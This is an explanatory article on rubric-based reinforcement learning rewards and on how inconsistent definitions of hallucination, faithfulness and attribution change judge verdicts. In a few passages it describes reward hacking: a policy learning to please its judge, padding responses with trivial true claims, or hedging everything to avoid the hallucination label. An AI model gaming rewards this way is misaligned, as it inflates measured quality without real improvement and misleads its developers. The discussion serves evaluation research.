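# Inconsistent definitions of faithfulness, attribution and hallucination in rubric-based training rewards

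## Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a piece of work. Developers now use rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A second model checks each response against the rubric, and a formula combines the results into a single number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained so that it produces responses with higher rewards. Many of these rubrics include criteria about truth and evidence. Some forbid hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported content. Others require faithfulness to a source document, or attribution, meaning that the citations in a response support its claims. Annotation guidelines, benchmarks and rewards define these terms differently, so a response that meets a "no hallucination" criterion in one training run can fail it in another.

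Rubrics provide rewards for tasks where a program cannot check the answer. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code, but it cannot check medical advice in that way. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of rubrics to educational measurement. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The rewards described below mostly use yes-or-no questions.

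### One prompt through training

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a rubric from their medical training data. The prompt describes a 50-year-old man of 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose) but recommends about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

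- weight 5: applies the correct formula for the bicarbonate requirement
- weight 5: recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours
- weight 4: explains why the first correction is only partial
- weight 3: shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the lower, safer dose
- weight 3: uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately
- weight 2: reads the blood values as a sign of severe acidosis that calls for caution
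- weight −1: does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection

The model in training, called the policy, answers the prompt several times; Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt. A judge, the model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, then marks every response. Write g = 1 if the judge finds that a criterion holds for the response and g = 0 if it does not, and write w for the weight. Positive weights belong to things a response should have, negative weights to things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

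R = ( Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ) / Σ |w| over all criteria

so that R always lies between 0 and 1. For the bicarbonate rubric the denominator is 23.

The reward alone does not determine the update. Most of the work discussed here trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. If r is the reward of one response, its advantage is

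A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy produces four responses instead of 16.

| Response | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every positive criterion and warns of overcorrection | 23 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| Recommends 150 mEq, explains the caution and the risk, omits the arithmetic and the patient's values | 12 | 0.52 | +0.10 |
| Uses the right formula and patient data, then prescribes all 780 mEq without a warning | 8 | 0.35 | −0.42 |
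| Calls the acidosis severe and urges caution, names no dose or risk | 2 | 0.09 | −1.21 |

A positive advantage makes the response more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable, with a larger change when the advantage is larger in magnitude. (Two further terms in the GRPO objective keep each step small and hold the policy near a reference model, usually its starting point.) The second response earns barely half the points but still gains probability because its score is above the group mean. In a stronger group, the same response with the same score would lose probability. A criterion that every response in the group meets, or that every response fails, cancels out of r − mean and doesn't affect which responses gain probability.

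GRPO in this form gives every token of a response, roughly every word, the same advantage. If the first response in the table contained one false sentence that no criterion caught, training would reinforce that sentence along with the rest. Earlier work scored smaller parts of a response. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate reward model for each of three error types, and the one for facts scored every sentence +1 or −1. Its error category, "incorrect or unverifiable facts", was judged against supplied passages and already combined two different faults.

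The arithmetic varies between implementations. *MatrixReward* (2026) computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, the number of responses. With 16 responses, this shrinks all advantages by about 3% without changing their signs. The table above uses G. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator because a group with identical rewards has a standard deviation of zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all sampled answers score alike, dividing by the small standard deviation makes the advantages large. One disputed verdict in an otherwise uniform group can therefore produce a big update.

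The reward formula also varies. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version that subtracts points for negative criteria, divides by the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The difference matters for criteria about falsehood. If a rubric includes the item "contains a false claim" at −5, a blank response gets five points for avoiding that fault under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, but none under the subtracting version. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a reward without a formula, where the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

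### Where rubrics come from

Clinicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. *Autorubric* (2026) uses 402 prompts, 80% for training and the rest for validation, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. Using experts is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics for about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. They gave the models a reference answer for each prompt and instructed them to produce 7 to 20 self-contained items, each with a weight and a label of Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In such a rubric, the reference answer largely determines what counts as correct. For example, the bicarbonate rubric includes the figure of 150 mEq because the reference answer did.

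That rubric is prompt-specific and would be useless for any other question, whereas general criteria apply to every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places both kinds on one scale, from fixed principles such as honesty to checklists for a single input. A specific criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" leaves a judge little to interpret. But to apply "contains correct information", one of the generic criteria that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge has to decide what "correct" means and what to check the response against. Criteria such as "no hallucination" are usually of this general kind.

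*Rubrics as Rewards* tested these options directly, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Prompt-specific rubrics with implicit aggregation beat that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. They were only slightly better than a baseline in which the judge compared the response with the reference answer. The fixed list of generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, which the paper attributes to generic items missing what each prompt required.

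To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues also trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Model-written rubrics based on reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, physician-written rubrics to 34.8%, and model-written rubrics without a reference answer to 32.0%. Rating without a rubric led to 23.9%. These scores suggest that the information in the reference answer matters more than who writes the rubric, although the gap of about one point between the top two is too small to rank them. In the main HealthBench experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test. Some of the 31% gain may therefore come from the policy learning to produce what GPT-4o-mini tends to rate highly, a mild form of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for). The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but hardly depends on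 a judge's opinion.

### Claims, entailment and judging errors

To apply a criterion such as "all claims are supported", a judge must first split the response into single checkable statements, a step called claim extraction that "recommends about 150 mEq" does not require. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which yields one claim about each state. The paper also shows that the splitting has no natural end, since the sentence equally implies "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". The share of supported claims therefore depends on how finely the response is split, and a writer can raise it by adding trivial true claims.

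Next, the judge checks each claim against a reference, which can be any text or evidence. A reference entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the reference is true. The sentence about plastic bags entails "New York implemented a plastic bag ban" and contradicts "New York has never had a plastic bag ban". It neither entails nor contradicts "New Jersey has a ban as well", which may still be true. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write R ⊨ c when the reference R gives sufficient evidence for the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. Much of the disagreement over hallucination concerns claims that meet neither condition, like the one about New Jersey.

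A false positive is a wrong "yes" and a false negative is a wrong "no", so the same mistake can be either, depending on what the judge is asked. Suppose a response contains an invented date and the judge passes it. Mahmoud and colleagues ask whether a criterion is met, so under the criterion "contains no hallucination" this is a false positive. Valjakka and colleagues ask whether an answer is hallucinated, so for them it is a false negative. The two papers also use different denominators. In the medical data of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives against the majority vote of three stronger models. These are shares of all verdicts, since they add up to 100% with the 82.9% that agreed. Valjakka and colleagues follow the usual convention and divide false positives by the number of answers that their human annotator labelled free of hallucination.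 The two sets of error rates are therefore not comparable without conversion.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues independently labelled the same 300 answers and reached a kappa of 0.808. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the annotators would have agreed on half the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.808 means they agreed on about 90% of the 300.

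### Where a definition enters

Somebody chooses a definition at nearly every step of this process, often without writing the choice down. The first choices are how to word a criterion and whether to give it a positive or negative weight. The last item in the bicarbonate rubric has weight −1 and describes a fault, "Does not mention the risks". A chemistry item by the same authors also has weight −1 but describes good behaviour: the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a certain constant for ionic compounds determines the solubility of boric acid. Read literally, the chemistry item penalises a correct answer. For their weighted-sum reward, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfall items a positive weight of 0.9 and stated that such items describe good behaviour. With that weight, the chemistry item rewards avoiding the error, but the bicarbonate item rewards leaving out the risks.

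The judge's instructions add rules that are not in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judge to fail a criterion with several parts unless the response meets all of them. The exception is a list after "such as", "for example" or "including", where one example is enough. So a criterion that asks for "support from sources such as clinical guidelines and trials" is easier to meet than one that asks for "support from clinical guidelines and trials".

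Designs also differ in the evidence used to judge support. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge is given the source passage but the policy is not. "Supported" therefore means supported by a text the policy couldn't read when it answered, whereas in a summarisation task the policy can read the document its summary is checked against. Other designs check claims against a short gold answer or search results, or leave the judge to rely on its own knowledge.

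Claim extraction requires deciding what counts as a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's method drops sentences that have no verifiable content and sentences whose context does not settle which of two readings is right, so a vague sentence is never checked for factuality. The formula that combines the verdicts also affects the definition, since "no unsupported claims" can mean zero reward after a single unsupported claim or a small deduction for each one.

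Verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several models the same medical responses, criteria and instructions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of stronger models on 92.1% of verdicts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 61.9%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited a criterion that the panel did not.

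## What makes two definitions of a criterion inconsistent

A choice of definition matters only if it changes a verdict. Suppose two developers want to stop a policy from making things up, and both use the criterion "no hallucination". A user asks for the capital of Australia, the reference answer is "Canberra", and the policy responds, "Canberra, which was founded in 1913." The first developer checks whether the reference supports everything in the response, and fails it because the reference contains no date. The second checks whether anything in the response is false, and passes it because the date is right.

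Two criteria are inconsistent when they share a name and a purpose but their operational definitions lead to different verdicts on the same response. An operational definition is the whole procedure for deciding whether a response meets a criterion: the wording, the judge's instructions, the evidence, any threshold and the judge itself. The construct is the quality this procedure should measure. Inconsistency differs from vagueness. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) distinguish clear definitions that conflict with other people's from definitions too vague for annotators to understand.

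### Five choices that fix a definition

Each row of the table shows a response on which two definitions of "no hallucination" disagree.

| Choice | Response | More lenient definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a claim is checked against | "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" | Checks the world: passes | Checks the one-word reference: fails |
| The unit judged | Three sentences, one with a wrong date | Judges each sentence: two of three pass | Judges the whole answer: fails |
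| How absent or unknown information counts | "Canberra. Its surveyor first saw the site in the rain", with no evidence either way | Only contradicted claims are faults: passes | Every unconfirmed claim is a fault: fails |
| How much partial satisfaction is enough | Ten claims, nine of them supported | Requires 80%: passes | Requires 100%: fails |
| How abstentions and hedges count | "It may be Sydney" | Only confident errors are faults: passes | Any wrong answer is a fault: fails |

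Published work differs on all five. Valjakka and colleagues had annotators judge whole answers, so one false detail made an answer a hallucination even when its main point was right. In one of the earlier studies they review, GPT-4 split model-written biographies into claims and the researchers labelled each claim by hand. Smaller units show where an error is, but evaluators still have to decide what to check each claim against.

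The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, generally count an added fact as a hallucination if the image cannot confirm it. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination when the picture shows a generic tropical beach, even if the photo was taken in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

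The threshold for partial satisfaction is often a number. Several of the studies that Valjakka and colleagues review label answers by their ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. One study accepted answers above 0.3, while others set the threshold at 0.5. An answer that scores 0.4 would therefore be labeled correct in the first study and a hallucination in the others.

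Definitions also differ on whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, annotators labelled a wrong answer given with hesitation as an error but not a hallucination. Only 35% of recent hallucination papers define hallucination as a confident error, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026).

With two options for each choice, there are already 32 possible definitions, and all of them could be called "no hallucination". Two judges given the same wording can also apply different definitions, because each judge fills in whatever the wording leaves open. Valjakka and colleagues gave two strong models the same short prompt, which favoured checking against the reference. Of 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 rejected 110 that the human annotator had accepted, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected only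 27. These figures fell to 20 and 17 with a second prompt, which told the judges to reject only contradictions and false specific claims. Most of the gap between the two judges therefore came from a choice that the first prompt left open.

### Noise, synonyms and differences between tasks

Conflicting verdicts can also come from random judge error, where the same judge grades the same response twice and gives different verdicts. The amount varies greatly between models. In the reruns of *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise of this kind. Averaging several runs reduces random error but doesn't resolve inconsistency, because each definition would still lead to the same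 verdict on every run.

Human annotators also disagree when they follow the same guideline, because they misread a passage or judge a borderline case differently. This disagreement can be small. In *Halluscoring 2026*, the two annotators reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 on answers from 17 models, even higher than in the study by Valjakka and colleagues. But a high kappa only shows that people can apply a guideline consistently. Two teams with different guidelines could each reach a kappa of 0.95 among their own annotators and still disagree with each other about every hedged answer.

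Two rubric items can have different names but measure the same quality. If a rubric lists "faithful to the source" and "no hallucination" as separate items and the judge applies the same procedure to both, the definitions are consistent, because no response receives conflicting verdicts. But the rubric counts the same error twice, so a response with one unsupported claim loses the points for both items.

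Finally, two tasks may need different definitions. A summary of a contract shouldn't add facts from elsewhere, even true ones, whereas extra detail in the answer to a trivia question may be welcome. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, observe that content that isn't in the source can be factual and even desirable, depending on the use. Valjakka and colleagues likewise limit their criticism to question answering and accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. This is why the definition of inconsistency requires a shared purpose. Two different procedures can be inconsistent if both are used for trivia bots, yet legitimately differ if one is used for a summariser and the other for a trivia bot. Problems arise when someone copies a criterion from one task to another, and *LLJ Cards*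 (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for model judges, tells users to check whether a criterion's original setting limits its reuse.

### A test for telling them apart

These cases can be separated by keeping the responses fixed and changing one thing at a time.

1. Run the same judge with the same definition again. The share of verdicts that flip is the noise floor. With human annotators, have a second person apply the same guideline.
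2. Reword the definition without changing its meaning and count the flips again.
3. Swap in the other definition, with the same judge and responses. If clearly more verdicts change than in the first two steps, the definitions really do differ. If not, they are probably two names for one quality, at least on these responses.
4. Ask whether both definitions serve the same purpose. If they do, a difference found in the third step is an inconsistency. If they don't, it is a difference between tasks.

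*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) carried out the first and third steps on a related criterion, deception in conversation, which it defines partly as stating more than the available evidence warrants. A GPT-5.5 judge found 82% of 120 conversations free of deception, and five reruns gave rates between 81% and 83%. *ASSERT* then changed only how much evidence the judge needed to flag a fault. The rate was about 80% when any plausible evidence was enough and above 90% when the evidence had to be direct and unambiguous. This gap is roughly five times the spread of the reruns. New conversations generated from the same scenarios moved the rate between 82% and 87%, so the noise floor is higher if the responses are not held fixed.

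Judges with similar overall rates can still disagree on individual conversations, so their verdicts have to be compared one by one. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the rate was 80%, two points from the rate with GPT-5.5. But the two judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations, and both flagged only 10 of the 36 that at least one flagged. Opus more often flagged mild concessions under user pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual slips.

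The second step is necessary because a change that preserves meaning can also alter verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their descriptions, and used a repeated run of each judge to subtract noise. The reversed scale did not agree better than the repeat in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and every judge showed some effect. Rerunning a fixed prompt cannot detect this sensitivity, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, and even three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate of it. Valjakka and colleagues controlled for prompt structure by writing a short and a structured version of both the faithfulness prompt and the factual-correctness prompt for one judge, GPT-5-mini. Changing the structure had no detectable effect on agreement with the human annotator,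 while changing the criterion improved agreement in both formats.

The direction of a judge's errors can help reveal a mismatch between definitions. Random errors should include both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, but under the faithfulness prompt GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 110 of the Llama answers and wrongly accepted one. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly rejected 20 and wrongly accepted 13. Direction alone proves little, though, because a weak judge can also err mostly in one direction. When Llama-3-8B applied the factual-correctness prompt to answers from Mistral-7B, it wrongly accepted 117 and wrongly rejected two, although it had passed a check on simple examples of the same rule. If changing the definition balances the errors, that is better evidence of a mismatch than the imbalance itself.

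Finding no difference between two definitions can also mislead, because a judge that barely responds to the quality being measured will return the same verdicts under any definition. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and had people decide which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at detecting that a claim now covered more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than that it had become more certain, for example because a hedge was removed. Before concluding that two definitions of hedging are equivalent, a developer should therefore test them on some responses written to get different verdicts under each.

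### How common the problem is

Researchers were naming evaluation criteria inconsistently before rubric rewards existed. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 separate evaluations and used 204 different names for the quality being measured. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what each one seemed to measure and found 71 distinct criteria. Papers used "fluency" for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. They used "readability" for 10 and "coherence" for eight.

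The grouping separates correctness relative to the input, which 29 evaluations measured, from correctness relative to something external, which eight measured. This is close to the distinction between source faithfulness and factual correctness. The survey also found several names for the first quality, which papers had called "correctness", "accuracy", "informativeness" and even "clarity".

Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria, so the annotators often had to guess, which makes the count of 71 less reliable. When they tested how consistently they assigned criteria, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level, ranged from 0.12 to 0.25. The exact figure of 15 for fluency therefore deserves little confidence. However, the general complaint is supported by the fact that trained readers could not agree on what a paper had measured. Belz, Mille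 and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, similarly concluded that it is generally unclear which human evaluations are comparable.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) report a larger study of more recent papers in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 on the main text-generation tasks. Model judges appeared in under 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation at 43%. Two annotators read a sample of 50 papers to see whether they stated what their automatic metrics measure. Only 21–36% of metric mentions named a criterion, a wide range because the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

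Of the 679 papers with model judges, 254 (37%) compared the judge with people. The headline figure of under 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, including those without a model judge. In the papers the team annotated by hand, median correlations between judges and people were near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, and moderately high for overall quality.

Yang and colleagues avoided simple text matching when grouping criteria because it tends to merge distinct ones, such as "factual correctness" and "factual consistency". But their classifier received only the name of each criterion, not its definition. The study therefore documents missing definitions but cannot show how often one name has several definitions, so the older survey is better evidence of inconsistency.

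The problem extends to training data. Coreference is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) finds that three coreference datasets define the term in subtly different ways. A model trained on one may score poorly on another because it has learned the first dataset's definition, and the low score then looks like a lack of ability.

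### Whether judges keep criteria apart

A precise definition of a criterion helps little if the judge confuses that criterion with similar ones. In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model built for grading, do this. They damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, with each edit aimed at one quality. In a summary of a chat about buying a tablet, one edit introduced a hallucination by adding that a speaker had long experience of reviewing gadgets. Another introduced a contradiction by reversing his advice about brands. A judge that distinguished the criteria would lower only the scores for the targeted quality and any broader quality that includes it.

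When a text was edited to contradict its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its average score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points, but it also lowered the score for grammaticality by 2.78, although the edited sentences were well formed. Additions like the one about gadget reviews lowered the "non-hallucination" score by 2.17 points but the "faithfulness" score by only 1.01, even though faithfulness was the broader criterion and was supposed to include non-hallucination. GPT-4 was better at detecting the targeted errors, but its scores on other criteria were more affected by them, and Prometheus was worst in both respects.

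Hu and colleagues also varied how fully they described each criterion, from a bare term to a detailed definition with a description of every score. Except on uncommon terms such as "non-hallucination", GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same each time, which suggests that it relied on its own understanding of the term. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the newer judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested responded strongly to a changed rule. The two experiments also varied different things, and a longer description of the same rule gives a judge less reason to change its verdict than a new rule does.

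More recently, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first choosing the better one overall and then deciding which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. When two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 83.6% of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was 89.2% for hallucination rate but only 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer, where guessing would give about 50%.

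The 25-point gap between hallucination rate and factual accuracy is surprising, since many rubrics treat the two as interchangeable. Some of it may come from the method. The analysis looks only at cases where judges disagree overall, which selects for disputes about correctness, because judges who disagree about which response is correct will often prefer different responses. It also drops comparisons in which a judge changed its answer when the two responses swapped places, which may remove many of the hard cases. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge who is reliable on one of these criteria is also reliable on the other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar unevenness among safety judges, who agreed well on whether a response was a refusal, which is easy to observe, and much less on whether it was safe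 or culturally sensitive.

Disagreement between judges on faithfulness is partly systematic. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score the same outputs and repeated the scoring ten times. For faithfulness, the standard deviation was 0.100 between judges and 0.043 within a judge. Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823, a gap that rerunning either model would not close.

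People mix up criteria too. Research on human rating calls this the halo effect: a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 models that scored student essays. On the two essay sets where models and people used the same scoring scheme, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. A common precaution is to have the judge assess each criterion in a separate call instead of reading the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main setting. Separate calls cost more and can change verdicts, so the choice between the two methods is also part of the operational definition.

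## Hallucination: unsupported, false or confidently wrong

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for three different faults: a claim that the model's source text doesn't support, a false claim, and a false claim stated with confidence. These meanings came from different tasks.

### Three definitions

In language research, the source-based definition came first. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, describe hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suits tasks where evaluators can compare the output with an input, such as summarising an article or turning a table of basketball results into prose. If R is the source and c is a claim in the output, c is a hallucination whenever R does not entail c. Ji and colleagues distinguish two cases:

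- **Intrinsic hallucination:** R contradicts c (R ⊨ ¬c). For example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021.
- **Extrinsic hallucination:** R neither entails nor contradicts c. For example, a text about COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China, and the summary adds that China has already started clinical trials.

Ji and colleagues accept that an extrinsic hallucination may be true and useful, but they find that most researchers treat such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. By this definition, a model hallucinates even when it reproduces a real person's phone number from its training data, since the number isn't in the input.

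Researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and in text generated from data, but more in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging. In machine translation, most papers use the word only for output unrelated to the source sentence.

The world-based definition counts a claim as a hallucination if it is false, whatever the source contains. It is common in question answering, where users often supply no source text. Ji and colleagues fit this task into their scheme by treating world knowledge as the source. If that source contains every fact, it either entails or contradicts any definite claim, so in principle there are no extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims the source neither supports nor contradicts. In practice, the category still applies to claims that the evaluator can't check.

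The confidence-based definition counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is false and the response expresses no uncertainty about it. This definition came with chatbots, which can say that they don't know. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defends it because a hedge warns readers to check a claim and a confident error does not. However, a model can avoid the label by hedging everything. The confidence requirement can also be applied whether claims are checked against a source or against the world, so "unsupported and stated with confidence" would be an equally coherent definition.

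The meanings of the subtypes have also shifted. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for summaries, calls an addition extrinsic only if it is both unsupported and untrue, which excludes many of the additions that Ji and colleagues meant to include. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a questionnaire about how reliable users find a model, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) describe intrinsic hallucinations as arising from "internal inconsistency", which suggests that the text contradicts itself rather than its source. Counts of "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" errors from different papers may therefore cover different kinds of error.

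### The definitions on hard cases

Suppose a user asks for help with a text that reads, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1947 and connects San Francisco to Marin County." The bridge actually opened in 1937. The table shows how each definition classifies five possible statements in the response.

| Statement | Source-based | World-based | Confidence-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a suspension bridge" (true addition) | Extrinsic hallucination | Acceptable | Acceptable |
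| "It may also carry trains" (hedged falsehood) | Extrinsic hallucination | Hallucination | Error, but not a hallucination |
| "I don't know how long it is" (abstention) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "It opened in 1947" (repeats the false source) | Acceptable | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "It opened in 1937" (corrects the source) | Intrinsic hallucination | Acceptable | Acceptable |

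A source-based judge and a world-based judge disagree about the opening year. Bao and colleagues accept this consequence of their source-based definition. If a passage contains the claim that water has a smell, they count "water is odorless" as a hallucination, although it is true.

The verdict on the hedged falsehood depends partly on claim extraction. If the judge drops the word "may", it checks "the bridge carries trains", which is false. If it keeps the hedge, it checks "the bridge may carry trains", which a lenient judge could accept. A world-based reward could therefore penalize or accept hedged falsehoods without anyone having chosen a policy on them.

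A plain abstention is not a hallucination under any of the three definitions. However, "The text doesn't give an opening date" would be a hallucination under all three, because it is a confident false claim about the text.

### How researchers use the word

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* classified the definitions of hallucination in 91 papers on text. The papers all had "hallucination" in their titles and were published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. 40% counted any factual error, however tentatively the model expressed it; 35% required a confident or plausible error; 21% meant content that was unfaithful to a supplied text; and 4% meant a response that contradicted itself.

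The 35% figure probably overstates how many papers exclude hedged errors, because "plausible" is a weaker condition than "confident". A response can hedge and still sound plausible, and the paper notes that nearly all output from current models is fluent enough to sound plausible. Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty.

The same team surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored hallucination papers. Twenty-three (95.8%) thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four (16.7%) said they had done so in their own work. The respondents answered before seeing the team's proposed definition, which makes leading questions less of a worry, but the sample is small. "Uncertainty" also covered both hedges in the text and statistical estimates of how unsure a model is, so the 95.8% figure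 is not about hedged answers alone.

Earlier reviews found similar disagreement, including two from 2024 that Müller and colleagues summarise. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 bibliographic databases for definitions of hallucination and found no consistent usage. Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers on natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. They found that definitions had drifted, and that researchers defined hallucination differently from how affected users experienced it. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, they also found that the share of papers with an explicit definition had fallen since 2021, and that about 40% of the people they asked preferred the word "fabrication".

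An explicit definition doesn't guarantee that the measurement follows it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defines hallucination as confident error, but its labels depend on how a model responds to many versions of the same question, with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings. If the response to the original question is not correct, the procedure assigns one of three labels:

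- **Semantic illusion**, if any version gets a correct answer. This counts as a hallucination.
- **Expressed uncertainty**, if no version gets a correct answer but at least one gets a hedge or an abstention. This doesn't count as a hallucination.
- **Confabulation**, if every version gets a wrong answer without a hedge. This counts as a hallucination.

Read literally, these rules count a model as hallucinating if it says "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly. They also don't count a confident falsehood as a hallucination if the model hedged when asked in another way. The test prompts have a large effect on the results. When the team added an instruction that invited the model to admit uncertainty, the share of confabulations among failed questions fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

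The distinction matters when using an existing hallucination detector as a judge. The team tested seven detectors that rely on uncertainty estimates. On average, the detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty (0.61), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). A reward built on such a detector might penalise a model more for admitting doubt than for being confidently wrong.

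### Two sets of annotation guidelines

Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark suspect passages in summaries by ten models. They thought a simple yes-or-no label would hide real disagreement, so they used three grades of hallucination:

- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- **Benign:** it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so readers would accept or even welcome it.
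- **Unwanted:** it contradicts the passage, or it is both unsupported and untrue.

A summary receives the worst label of any passage in it, and "questionable" counts as worse than "benign".

The specialists agreed less when the middle grades were included. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes alone, 0.679 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class. These figures were measured after a round of discussion. Before it, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, and the specialists had often overlooked errors that their colleagues found.

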